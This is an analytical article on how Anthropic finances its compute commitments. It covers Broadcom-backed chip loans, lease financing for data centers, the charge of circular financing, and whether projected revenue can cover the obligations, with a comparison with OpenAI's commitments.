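A larger chip loan followed on October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new special purpose vehicle that will buy AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. At the price of the first TPUs, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 GW, roughly half the 3.5 GW Anthropic is due to get through Broadcom.

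The three banks are arranging the senior loans, which have the first claim on the equipment. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story, puts them at about $43.5 billion. Broadcom supports these loans by taking on some of the risk that the chips will lose value faster than expected. 황 (2026) notes in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* that Broadcom hasn't published the terms.

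Broadcom's support covers about 69% of the second financing, compared with 87% of the first. As far as the announcement shows, investors are providing the other $19.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, more than four times the unprotected amount in June. This suggests that lenders have become more willing to rely on Anthropic itself, though they may also be charging more to do so.

Even so, Broadcom could now owe up to about $72.5 billion across the two deals, or 63% of the AI chip revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time.

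Broadcom and its partners want the AI XPV Platform to support more than 20 GW for Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would cost about $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt as in its first two deals, its guarantees would total between $475 billion and $580 billion. The guarantees shrink as customers pay rent, but Broadcom would have to give most of them within about two years, before rent payments had reduced them much.

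Broadcom is unlikely to be able to support that much debt, so the plan needs lenders who will accept less protection. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, called even the first guarantee a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips, because Broadcom has less money than Nvidia.

In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan with six financial companies to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over the long term. According to 황, the investors are supposed to judge the value of the computing equipment, and no chipmaker is supposed to take on the risk that the equipment loses value. If the plan works, it will be better evidence of confidence in AI chips than a loan that Broadcom guarantees.

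### Broadcom's credit for the rent

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly. Anthropic will receive none of it in cash and can use the credit only for rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. When a quarterly payment is due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note promising to pay later. The full $42 billion would cover about 20 months of rent if the $125.2 billion total falls due evenly over five years.

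The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it, so the interest compounds. Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% or about $1.9 billion at 13%.

This credit costs more than any of the loans for the first TPUs, including the B notes, so Anthropic has little reason to use it while it has enough cash. The company told investors that it didn't expect to issue any notes before its IPO. The credit is most useful as a reserve in case revenue falls short of expectations.

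Anthropic may not be able to use Broadcom's credit in a serious crisis. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's rent due at once and limit its use of the credit to pay it. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

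The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the financing. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom has "potential conflicts of interest" because it is both a supplier and a lender. If Anthropic fell behind on its payments, for instance, Broadcom would have more bargaining power over the price of the next chips.

The $42 billion and the $63 billion probably overlap, since some of the same chips may be counted in both. Broadcom describes the second chip loan as part of its existing capacity agreement with Anthropic, and the credit line covers rent on Broadcom equipment.

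### How a lease pays for a data center

Developers used similar financing for the five Fluidstack data centers. At each site, a separate company borrowed money to build the data center and will repay the loan from Fluidstack's rent. The loans range from $1.3 billion at Abernathy to $5.7 billion at Meridian Arc.

Lake Mariner in New York shows why lenders accept this. TeraWulf's project there borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Repaying that over ten years, the length of Fluidstack's initial lease, would take about $470 million a year. Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner isn't public, but at the rate it pays in Abernathy, the 378 megawatts would bring in about $870 million a year. That would leave about $400 million a year to cover operating costs and any shortfall in income.

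The rent depends on Fluidstack, which relies on payments from Anthropic, so Google backs the rent. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. It also gains more places to install TPUs.

At Barber Lake, the site developed by Cipher, the rent guarantee is worth $1.4 billion, or about 80% of the debt. Converge Digest attributes the guarantee to Anthropic, but Epoch AI reports that Google backs the rent at all five sites. A guarantee from Anthropic would do little for lenders, whose main worry is whether Anthropic will pay.

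Google's support at Lake Mariner doesn't protect lenders during construction, because it starts only when each building's lease begins. TeraWulf has promised to pay to complete the buildings. Epoch AI thinks possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support help explain why the interest rate is still 7.75%.

At Hawesville, where Anthropic leases the building directly, TeraWulf told investors that it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the rent but didn't name the company. Anthropic may therefore need a more creditworthy company to back its rent even without an intermediary. AMD could play a similar role, since the Wall Street Journal reported that it might guarantee some of the debt for future Anthropic data centers.

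Loans for power plants are harder to protect. If Anthropic leaves, a lender can try to sell the chips or lease the building to another tenant, but a gas generator that isn't connected to the grid has no other customer nearby. Global Data Center Hub concludes that a 20-year power contract depends mainly on Anthropic's ability to pay for two decades. The financing for such a plant is therefore at risk for longer than the chip loans, which should be fully repaid in about five years.

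### Nscale's $71 billion campus

Neoclouds also borrow against contracts, but they have to finance the chips as well as the building. Anthropic's building should account for roughly $24 billion of the $71 billion cost of Nscale's West Virginia campus.

The Energy Mag reports that Nscale has $51 billion of signed orders, and that Anthropic's contract makes up almost 90% of them. A lender would judge the project mainly by that contract and want a claim on the chips and Anthropic's payments.

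The contract pays an average of $7.5 billion a year for six years. If lenders provided 80% of the $24 billion at 9% interest, to be repaid over the same six years, Nscale would owe them about $4.3 billion a year. That would leave about $3.2 billion a year for electricity, staff, taxes and profit, so on paper the contract can easily support the loan.

The remaining 20%, nearly $5 billion, is difficult for Nscale to raise, since it booked only about $100 million in a recent quarter. Lenders generally want the owner to put in this money first because it absorbs the first losses. This is presumably one reason Nscale was planning to sell shares in New York.

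Lenders also face the risk that Nscale runs out of money halfway through construction. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover this because Anthropic pays only for capacity it receives, so the lenders would have an unfinished building and no rent. A large supplier could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the debt, as Broadcom and Google have done elsewhere. Nvidia is the obvious candidate because Nscale will buy its chips, but Nvidia has become more selective about supporting neoclouds. That may help explain why Nscale still hadn't secured the money in mid-November.

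### The charge that the money goes in a circle

Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, argues that the AI boom funds itself in a loop and that Anthropic's IPO would pass the risk to ordinary investors (Gibson, 2026, *Anthropic's $2trn IPO puts AI's circular money machine on trial*). His argument depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

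Anthropic receives money from suppliers that it also pays. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute. Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which will pay Nscale and Lambda for servers full of Nvidia chips.

Critics also argue, correctly, that these payments make the suppliers look more successful. Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest customer for AI computing in 2027, when Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to reach about $115 billion. Suppliers also report a profit when their Anthropic shares rise in value. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain on its holdings in private companies, mostly from Anthropic, without selling the stock.

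Such gains depend on estimates. In November, Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, more than Amazon's gain that quarter.

Critics next claim that higher sales and share prices let suppliers put still more money into Anthropic, which then orders more chips. This is plausible for Broadcom, whose guarantees are worth more to lenders when its own business is growing. But to prove that anyone has ordered too many chips, critics also have to show that Anthropic is buying more compute than its customers will pay for, and that it couldn't or wouldn't do so without its suppliers' help.

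#### Money from outside the circle

Anthropic's customers brought in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, enough to cover its $8.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense nearly twice over. Google and Amazon also agreed to buy $15 billion of its shares during that period. That money could have covered the whole expense too, and nobody can trace which money did.

Cloud marketplaces, where suppliers such as Amazon sell Claude to their own customers, provided 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, up from 11% in 2023. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue. This makes Anthropic dependent on them, but a bank that buys Claude through Amazon is still an outside customer. The revenue is circular only when Amazon, Google or Microsoft buys Claude for its own use, and how much they buy isn't public.

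All of the suppliers' actual and possible share purchases, plus Broadcom's guarantees and credit, total about $190 billion, only roughly a fifth of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations. That sum leaves out Google's guarantees at the Fluidstack sites, but it probably counts some Broadcom support twice. Customers, other shareholders and unprotected lenders would have to provide the rest.

Suppliers matter more in the short run. Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic up to $35 billion in further funding, about half of what it has to pay in the year to September 2027.

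#### The comparison with aircraft

The loans for Anthropic's chips work in much the same way as aircraft financing. Airlines lease many of their planes from companies that borrow to buy them, and aircraft manufacturers sometimes lend to customers or guarantee what a plane will be worth later. In either industry, this kind of financing doesn't prove that demand is weak.

The comparison with aircraft financing is weaker when it comes to resale. A passenger plane can fly for more than 20 years, and hundreds of airlines can use it. A TPU may be out of date in five years, and few companies can run it. TPU lenders therefore can't rely on resale as much as aircraft lenders can, and they depend more on Anthropic and Broadcom.

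In the late 1990s, telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to new telephone and internet companies to help them buy network equipment. Internet use kept growing, but many of those companies had built too much too early and couldn't repay. Demand for Claude could likewise grow and still fall short of the capacity Anthropic has ordered.

Another worry is that the loans depend on so few companies. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, earning enough revenue. Lenders to AI data centers may hold loans for chips, buildings and power plants that all depend on the same tenant, whereas aircraft lenders can spread their loans over many airlines.

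#### What the conditions do

Some of the suppliers' funding is conditional. Google has set revenue targets for Anthropic that make Google's money harder to get if customers stop buying Claude. These targets are the best answer to the charge of circular financing, but they would be more convincing if the companies published them, because very low targets would offer no protection.

Amazon's milestones are much weaker because its funding becomes available as Anthropic gets more compute from Amazon, whether or not customers need it. This helps Anthropic pay for new capacity as it arrives, but it also closely fits the critics' description, because Amazon is funding a company whose bill from Amazon is rising.

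### Telling healthy credit from inflated demand

The clearest warning sign would be Anthropic drawing heavily on Broadcom's $42 billion credit line for several quarters, which would suggest that it had leased more equipment than its customers were paying for. The credit line lets Anthropic cover its chip rent with notes at 9% interest instead of cash from revenue, leaving Broadcom to supply equipment in return for a promise of later payment. A few notes during a temporary cash shortage would mean little.

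Anthropic could also publish what share of its revenue comes from its suppliers' own use of Claude. If that share stays small, most of the demand comes from other customers. A rising share would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that more people are using Claude in Microsoft's Copilot.

Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which a company with idle chips wouldn't normally do. This is good evidence of a shortage in 2026, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic will need all the compute that arrives in 2028.

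Lenders' terms will show how outside investors judge that later risk. The $19.5 billion of debt without Broadcom's support is encouraging, but its interest rate matters as much as its size. If investors fund the next few gigawatts at similar rates with smaller guarantees, they probably expect Anthropic's rent to cover the debt. If Broadcom has to guarantee nearly all the debt again, or Google eases its revenue conditions so that Anthropic can keep ordering, the suppliers will be subsidizing demand that lenders no longer trust.

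## Whether revenue can cover years of fixed compute bills

Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much its customers will want. Dario Amodei described the problem at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, in December 2025. Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, and it may not earn enough to pay for the compute if it orders too much.

Buying too much compute is more dangerous than buying too little. Suppose an AI company expects $100 billion of revenue and commits to $55 billion of compute. If demand is twice what it expected, the company misses out on sales but stays financially healthy. If demand is half what it expected, the compute costs more than the company's entire revenue.

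EconoTimes reports that Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. The 10th percentile is the level of demand Anthropic thinks it has a 90% chance of exceeding. A company that follows this rule should usually be short of compute, as Anthropic was for much of 2026.

Anthropic had about $105 billion of purchase and lease obligations at the end of that month. By November 2026 it had $900.9 billion, and critics say it has abandoned the rule.

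### Why Anthropic signed so much before its IPO

Many of Anthropic's large compute contracts last around six years, and it signed most of them in the twelve months before its shares began trading. The best-supported reason is that demand exceeded supply. Claude Code reached $1 billion of annualized revenue within six months of its launch in mid-2025, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Cowork then brought similar demand from office workers. InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Amodei told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. That only makes sense as an annual rate, since run-rate revenue roughly tripled during the quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would be about 80-fold growth.

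When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it listed more compute for Claude among the uses of the money.

The contracts are long partly because suppliers borrow money to buy the chips. A supplier that borrows $1 billion has to repay about $200 million a year, plus interest, if the customer signs for five years. With a two-year contract, it would have to charge more than twice as much per year or hope to find another customer later. Anthropic could therefore get lower prices by signing for longer.

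Without the capacity secured in these deals, investors would also have had little reason to believe Anthropic's revenue projection for 2028, which Parekh reports is about $190 billion to $200 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $20 billion to $26 billion a year per gigawatt, if it was using 2.6 to 3.4 GW. At that rate, it would need roughly 7 to 10 GW to reach the projection.

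It is unclear how much this affected the timing. Anthropic might have negotiated better terms after the IPO, with more cash and a public record of its profits. But it was already limiting how much customers could use Claude, and a new data center takes at least a year to build.

### Revenue and profit in 2026

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly $7.3 billion in 2025, about 160% of its $4.6 billion in revenue. The share fell to 55% in the first half of 2026, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

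| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | About 72 cents | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 48 cents | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 58 cents | Loss of $567 million |

The revenue figures come from the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter compute cost and operating loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

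Anthropic has said that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. That was true in the second quarter, when it earned about $2.08, but in the third it earned only $1.71.

SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June, as the newsletter Analytics Drift pointed out, and the discount helped Anthropic's second-quarter profit. Two months at the full rate would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of about 40% would account for the whole profit. But SpaceX was still bringing the capacity online, so Anthropic was also getting less compute.

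Besides the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, Anthropic's third-quarter costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation matching program, according to Rijo. Without that charge, the quarter's operating loss would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted in July that the company would earn more than $1 billion that quarter.

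Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and stock-based pay, was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports a far larger loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, much of it from a one-off charge. Mowshowitz explains that the roughly $80 billion loss in the first half came from notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. When the shares became more valuable, the company had to record the increase as a loss, but it paid nobody, so that loss doesn't affect whether it can pay for compute.

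### Comparing the bills with revenue

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, according to the payment schedule in its filing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it can't cover the bill unless revenue grows or it uses its savings.

To keep its $70.7 billion compute bill at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $129 billion of revenue over those twelve months, which requires 27% growth every quarter. Run-rate revenue grew 23% from July to October, from $65 billion to $80 billion. If revenue keeps growing at that rate each quarter, it will total about $117 billion over the twelve months, and compute will take 60% of it.

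Anthropic can afford to spend more than 55% of its revenue on compute. In the third quarter, its other costs, excluding donations and pay in shares, came to about 27% of revenue, so it could spend about 73% on compute before it started to use up cash. Keeping all the SpaceX capacity for the full year could add around $15 billion to the compute bill, which would bring it to almost exactly 73% of revenue.

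From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. If they take up 55% of revenue, Anthropic needs about $213 billion of revenue a year. The table shows what happens if revenue grows steadily from its third-quarter level.

| Yearly growth | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Share owed for compute | Average yearly revenue, October 2027 to December 2030 | Share owed for compute |
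|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 104% | $68 billion | 173% |
| 25% | $78 billion | 90% | $128 billion | 92% |
| 50% | $88 billion | 80% | $222 billion | 53% |
| 100% | $107 billion | 66% | $558 billion | 21% |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow at least about 48% a year until 2030 to average $213 billion in the later period. It grew almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but the company would have to sustain the annual rate for years. If revenue grows 23% a quarter until September 2027, 19% a year will be enough after that.

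Anthropic projects slightly less than $213 billion in revenue for 2028. If that year's compute bill is average, it will take about 60% of the projected revenue, which is below the 73% limit.

#### Canceling or reselling capacity

Anthropic could also reduce its bills, but the schedule probably already excludes payments to SpaceX, its largest cancelable supplier, after September 2027. If so, leaving SpaceX wouldn't bring the bill below $117 billion a year, and staying until May 2029 would raise it.

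| Case | Average yearly bill, October 2027 to December 2030 | Yearly revenue needed at a 55% share |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule as it stands | $117 billion | $213 billion |
| Anthropic keeps SpaceX until May 2029 | $136 billion | $248 billion |
| Anthropic cancels the large Lambda contract | $111 billion | $203 billion |
| Anthropic resells a quarter of its capacity at half price | $103 billion | $186 billion |

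If the total includes the full SpaceX ceiling, leaving early would save about $19 billion a year, and Anthropic would need about $178 billion in revenue.

The Lambda row assumes that payments would be spread evenly over the whole period if Anthropic didn't cancel. Anthropic can cancel only because Lambda missed a deadline, and could lose that right if the companies renegotiate.

Reselling is the least certain option. It isn't clear how many of Anthropic's contracts allow it, and a supplier such as Google might not want Anthropic competing with it for cloud business. SpaceX has shown that an AI developer can earn a great deal by renting out spare chips, but it did so during a shortage. Anthropic would probably have spare capacity only when demand for AI was weak, and other companies would then be trying to rent out theirs too. Half price may then be optimistic, especially for TPUs, which few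 companies can use.

### Customers can leave much sooner than Anthropic can

Herrera and Kahn report that many businesses that use Claude can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's chip leases run for five years, its contracts with the big cloud companies for six and a half to ten years, and some of its building and power agreements for twenty.

In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is revenue from signed contracts for services it hasn't yet provided. This is slightly less than one quarter's revenue, and would pay for less than two months of the compute due in the following year. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations in June were more than 50 times as large.

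The company tells investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the past year. But these figures come from a year of exceptional growth and don't show how customers would behave if a competitor released a better model.

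Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% that quarter, so customers were not leaving in large numbers. But a leading AI company can stop growing quite suddenly. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

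Anthropic could also lose revenue without losing customers. If competition forced it to cut prices by 15% and usage stayed the same, the cut would eliminate its adjusted operating profit in a quarter like the third. Lower prices would probably increase usage, but Anthropic would need spare compute to serve the extra demand.

Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. It earns less per token, but the customer is committed for the length of the contract. A business that expects AI prices to keep falling has good reason to refuse, so Anthropic may have to offer large discounts to get long contracts.

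### What a scarce server earns

Supporters of the spending reply that each new server earns far more than it costs. Parekh gives an estimate for the River Bend site in Louisiana. If its 245 megawatts of computing capacity opened a month early and were used only to serve customers, Anthropic could earn about $1.3 billion in extra revenue. Leasing the chips from a cloud company might cost about $200 million for that month. Revenue from the site could therefore fall by about 85% and still cover the lease.

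Anthropic rented expensive capacity from SpaceX because a server can be worth renting even at three times the normal rate if customers are waiting to use it.

The estimate, which works out to about $64 billion of revenue per gigawatt per year, shouldn't be applied to all of Anthropic's compute. It is roughly two and a half to three times what Anthropic earned per gigawatt in the third quarter, and training explains most of the difference. Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on serving customers, so at most about a third of its compute brings in revenue directly. A third of $64 billion is about $21 billion, which is close to the actual figure.

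If money ran short, Anthropic could use more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for training. But it can't stop training for long, because Claude would fall behind its competitors and customers who can leave at short notice would have a reason to do so.

The compute shortage may also not last. Anthropic will pay for most of this capacity between 2027 and 2030, when many other companies also plan to open new data centers. The Louisiana estimate uses today's prices and assumes that customers will use everything Anthropic can supply. It is strong evidence that Anthropic needed more compute in 2026, but is of little use for predicting what a server will earn in 2029.

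### Cash from the IPO

Anthropic can pay some of each year's compute bills from its cash reserves instead of that year's revenue. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand.

The IPO raised another $81.3 billion from the sale of about 980 million shares at $83 each, CBS News reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) puts the total at $93.5 billion, while Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, puts it at $119.5 billion. The three totals are compatible. Banks that manage an IPO can usually buy up to 15% more shares, which would add $12.2 billion and bring the total to $93.5 billion. A separate $26 billion share sale that Anthropic planned alongside the IPO accounts for the rest.

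Anthropic should therefore have about $250 billion before fees, more than half of what it owes through 2030. The money could also earn around $12 billion in its first year at the 4.8% that two-year US government bonds paid in early December. Google and Amazon have offered further funding, but with conditions.

#### The share price and the fall in AI stocks

Anthropic went public during a steep fall in AI shares. Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 17.9%, according to a chart in Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while the Nasdaq fell 2.25% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade*, 2026).

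| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| IPO price | $83.00 |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 |
| November 19, close | About $97 |
| Week of November 23, lowest price | $73.85 |
| November 30, close | $106.45 |
| December 3, close | $121.04 |

Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading (Almazora, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, 2026) and dropped below the IPO price the following week. They later recovered (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). The December 3 price (AiSeek, *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*, 2026) was 46% above the IPO price.

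Late that day, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds that copy the index will have to buy the shares, so some of the recent demand may come from traders who anticipated those purchases.

A high share price makes it cheaper for Anthropic to raise money. At $121 a share, it could raise $10 billion by selling about 83 million new shares, while at the November low it would have had to sell about 135 million. But the price would probably be low when Anthropic most needed the money, after demand for Claude had disappointed.

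The fall in other AI shares affects Anthropic through its suppliers. The Nasdaq lost another 2.4% on December 4, and Broadcom, AMD and CoreWeave all fell sharply. Suppliers with weaker shares may find it harder to finance the data centers they have promised. Anthropic generally wouldn't have to pay for capacity that never arrived, which would reduce its bills but also the revenue it could earn.

Shareholders also expect much more revenue than Anthropic needs to pay its bills. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify even its May valuation of $965 billion. Growth of 50% a year would produce about $330 billion. At $121 a share, the company is worth roughly $2.2 trillion, so it could be a bad investment even if it meets all its obligations.

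### Whether the deals fit Amodei's rule

Anthropic's obligations grew more than eightfold between December 2025 and November 2026, but so did its revenue. It had about $11.60 of obligations for every dollar of run-rate revenue at the end of 2025, and about $11.30 in November 2026, based on October's run rate.

That isn't enough to satisfy the rule. Revenue was doubling every few months in early 2026, so even a pessimistic forecast could include a lot of growth. By the autumn, run-rate revenue was growing only 23% in three months, so the same ratio of obligations to revenue is now riskier.

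Amodei said he aimed to make sure Anthropic could still pay if demand fell short, so a better test is how slowly revenue could grow before the company ran out of money. Suppose Anthropic starts with $250 billion, pays only what is already in the schedule, and keeps its other cash costs at 27% of revenue. If revenue grew 25% a year, the company would use about $90 billion of its savings by the end of 2030. If revenue didn't grow, it would use about $240 billion, leaving about $10 billion.

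These figures leave out Anthropic's agreement to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of additional TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. If three-quarters of that falls due by the end of 2030, Anthropic would need revenue to grow about 17% a year for its savings to last until then. Interest on the savings would slightly lower the growth needed, while price cuts or new compute deals would raise it.

The deals therefore fit the rule if Anthropic sees no more than a 10% chance of growing more slowly than about 17% a year until 2030. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published its forecasts. Growth of 17% a year looks achievable for a company whose revenue rose 47% in its slowest quarter of 2026, and the claim that Anthropic has abandoned the rule goes too far. Still, the chance of falling short could be higher than 10%, because Anthropic would need to keep growing for more than four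 years, and OpenAI has already gone two months without growth. The plan depends on the $250 billion to stay within the rule, since without it even 25% growth would leave Anthropic unable to pay its bills in the first year.

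## How Anthropic's commitments compare with those of OpenAI and others

Anthropic has to pay about $452 billion for compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030. OpenAI's known contracts would cost it about $614 billion over roughly the same period, and it has less revenue than Anthropic. These totals count different kinds of commitments, and much of the gap disappears when both include all the compute the companies have arranged to use, so they may overstate how much more cautious Anthropic has been.

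### What a fair comparison needs

Two companies' totals are comparable only if they cover the same kind of commitment, the same years and the same parts of the supply chain. A forecast includes compute that nobody has ordered yet, while a minimum commitment leaves out compute that a company expects to use but doesn't have to buy. A 20-year lease adds more to a company's total than a five-year lease at the same annual rent, but both add the same amount to its 2027 bill. One total may list chips and buildings separately, while another includes them in the price of a cloud contract. A $100 billion bill is also much harder to pay for a company with $50 billion of sales than for one with $400 billion.

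In September 2026, Parekh compared Anthropic's $517 billion with OpenAI's $750 billion and concluded that OpenAI led in dollars committed, though he called these "very fluid metrics". However, the $517 billion was the full value of deals Anthropic had made, with no end date, while the $750 billion was a forecast of OpenAI's spending through 2030, whether or not it had signed for the compute. The gigawatt figures weren't directly comparable either, because Parekh compared the total of 30 GW that OpenAI plans to have by 2030 with the 14.8 GW in Anthropic's recent deals.

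Comparing the $750 billion with the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's filing would be just as misleading in the other direction, because about half of Anthropic's total falls due after 2030.

### OpenAI's changing totals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in November 2025 that the company had about $1.4 trillion of commitments over the next eight years. Most later figures have been much lower.

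| Date | Total | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Commitments, according to Altman |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Target for compute spending |
| By June 2026 | $665 billion | Through 2030 | Forecast of compute spending |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 | Updated forecast |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure, in a private presentation |
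| November 2026 | $614 billion | Through 2030 | An outside estimate for known contracts |

The February figure is less than half of the $1.4 trillion, but it also covers about three fewer years. If OpenAI had planned to spend the $1.4 trillion in equal yearly amounts, it would have spent $875 billion over five years. Spending normally rises as data centers open, so the original plan for those years was probably smaller. The cut for that period was therefore at most about 30%, and it may have been much less.

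The $1.4 trillion may also have included construction that OpenAI's partners pay for. Building 30 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt would cost $1.5 trillion, close to Altman's number.

There is no public list of deals that OpenAI dropped between the two totals, and its largest contracts haven't shrunk. In November 2026, the Oracle contract was still worth about $300 billion and the Microsoft contract $250 billion. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* that OpenAI expanded its Amazon contract to $138 billion over eight years, including 2 GW of Trainium chips.

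OpenAI will lead the design and financing of its 3.2 GW data center project in Georgia, which it hadn't done at similar sites, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

By July, OpenAI was raising its forecasts again. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes the increase as a way to give OpenAI's models an edge while compute is scarce. The private presentation gave a higher figure of $856 billion, 43% above the February target. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out.

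The same presentation projects that OpenAI's revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. If revenue grew at that rate every year, OpenAI would take in about $760 billion over the five years, less than it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure alone. It expects to use up $278 billion of cash, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Stan explains that cash use can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction.

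OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

### What OpenAI has signed

Chang (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO. There is no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's, so outsiders have to rely on announcements and disclosures by OpenAI's suppliers.

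AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed compute contracts at their full value, including ceilings, and arrives at $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. This comparison is fairer than most because it applies one method to both companies and leaves out building leases.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts differ more in their terms than in their totals. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The $218 billion equals the sum of the SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai deals at their maximum values. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon total $688 billion, and no public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel them. OpenAI can cancel part of its other $42.4 billion in contracts with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras.

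Leases could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building data centers for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas and reports a backlog of about $439 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If OpenAI were responsible for all of it, its contracts and leases would total about $1.17 trillion, more than Anthropic's $900.9 billion. But SB Energy calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate" and expects to record only about $1 billion of it as revenue within two years. It also postponed a share sale planned for September because investors valued the company at less than the $50 billion it wanted.

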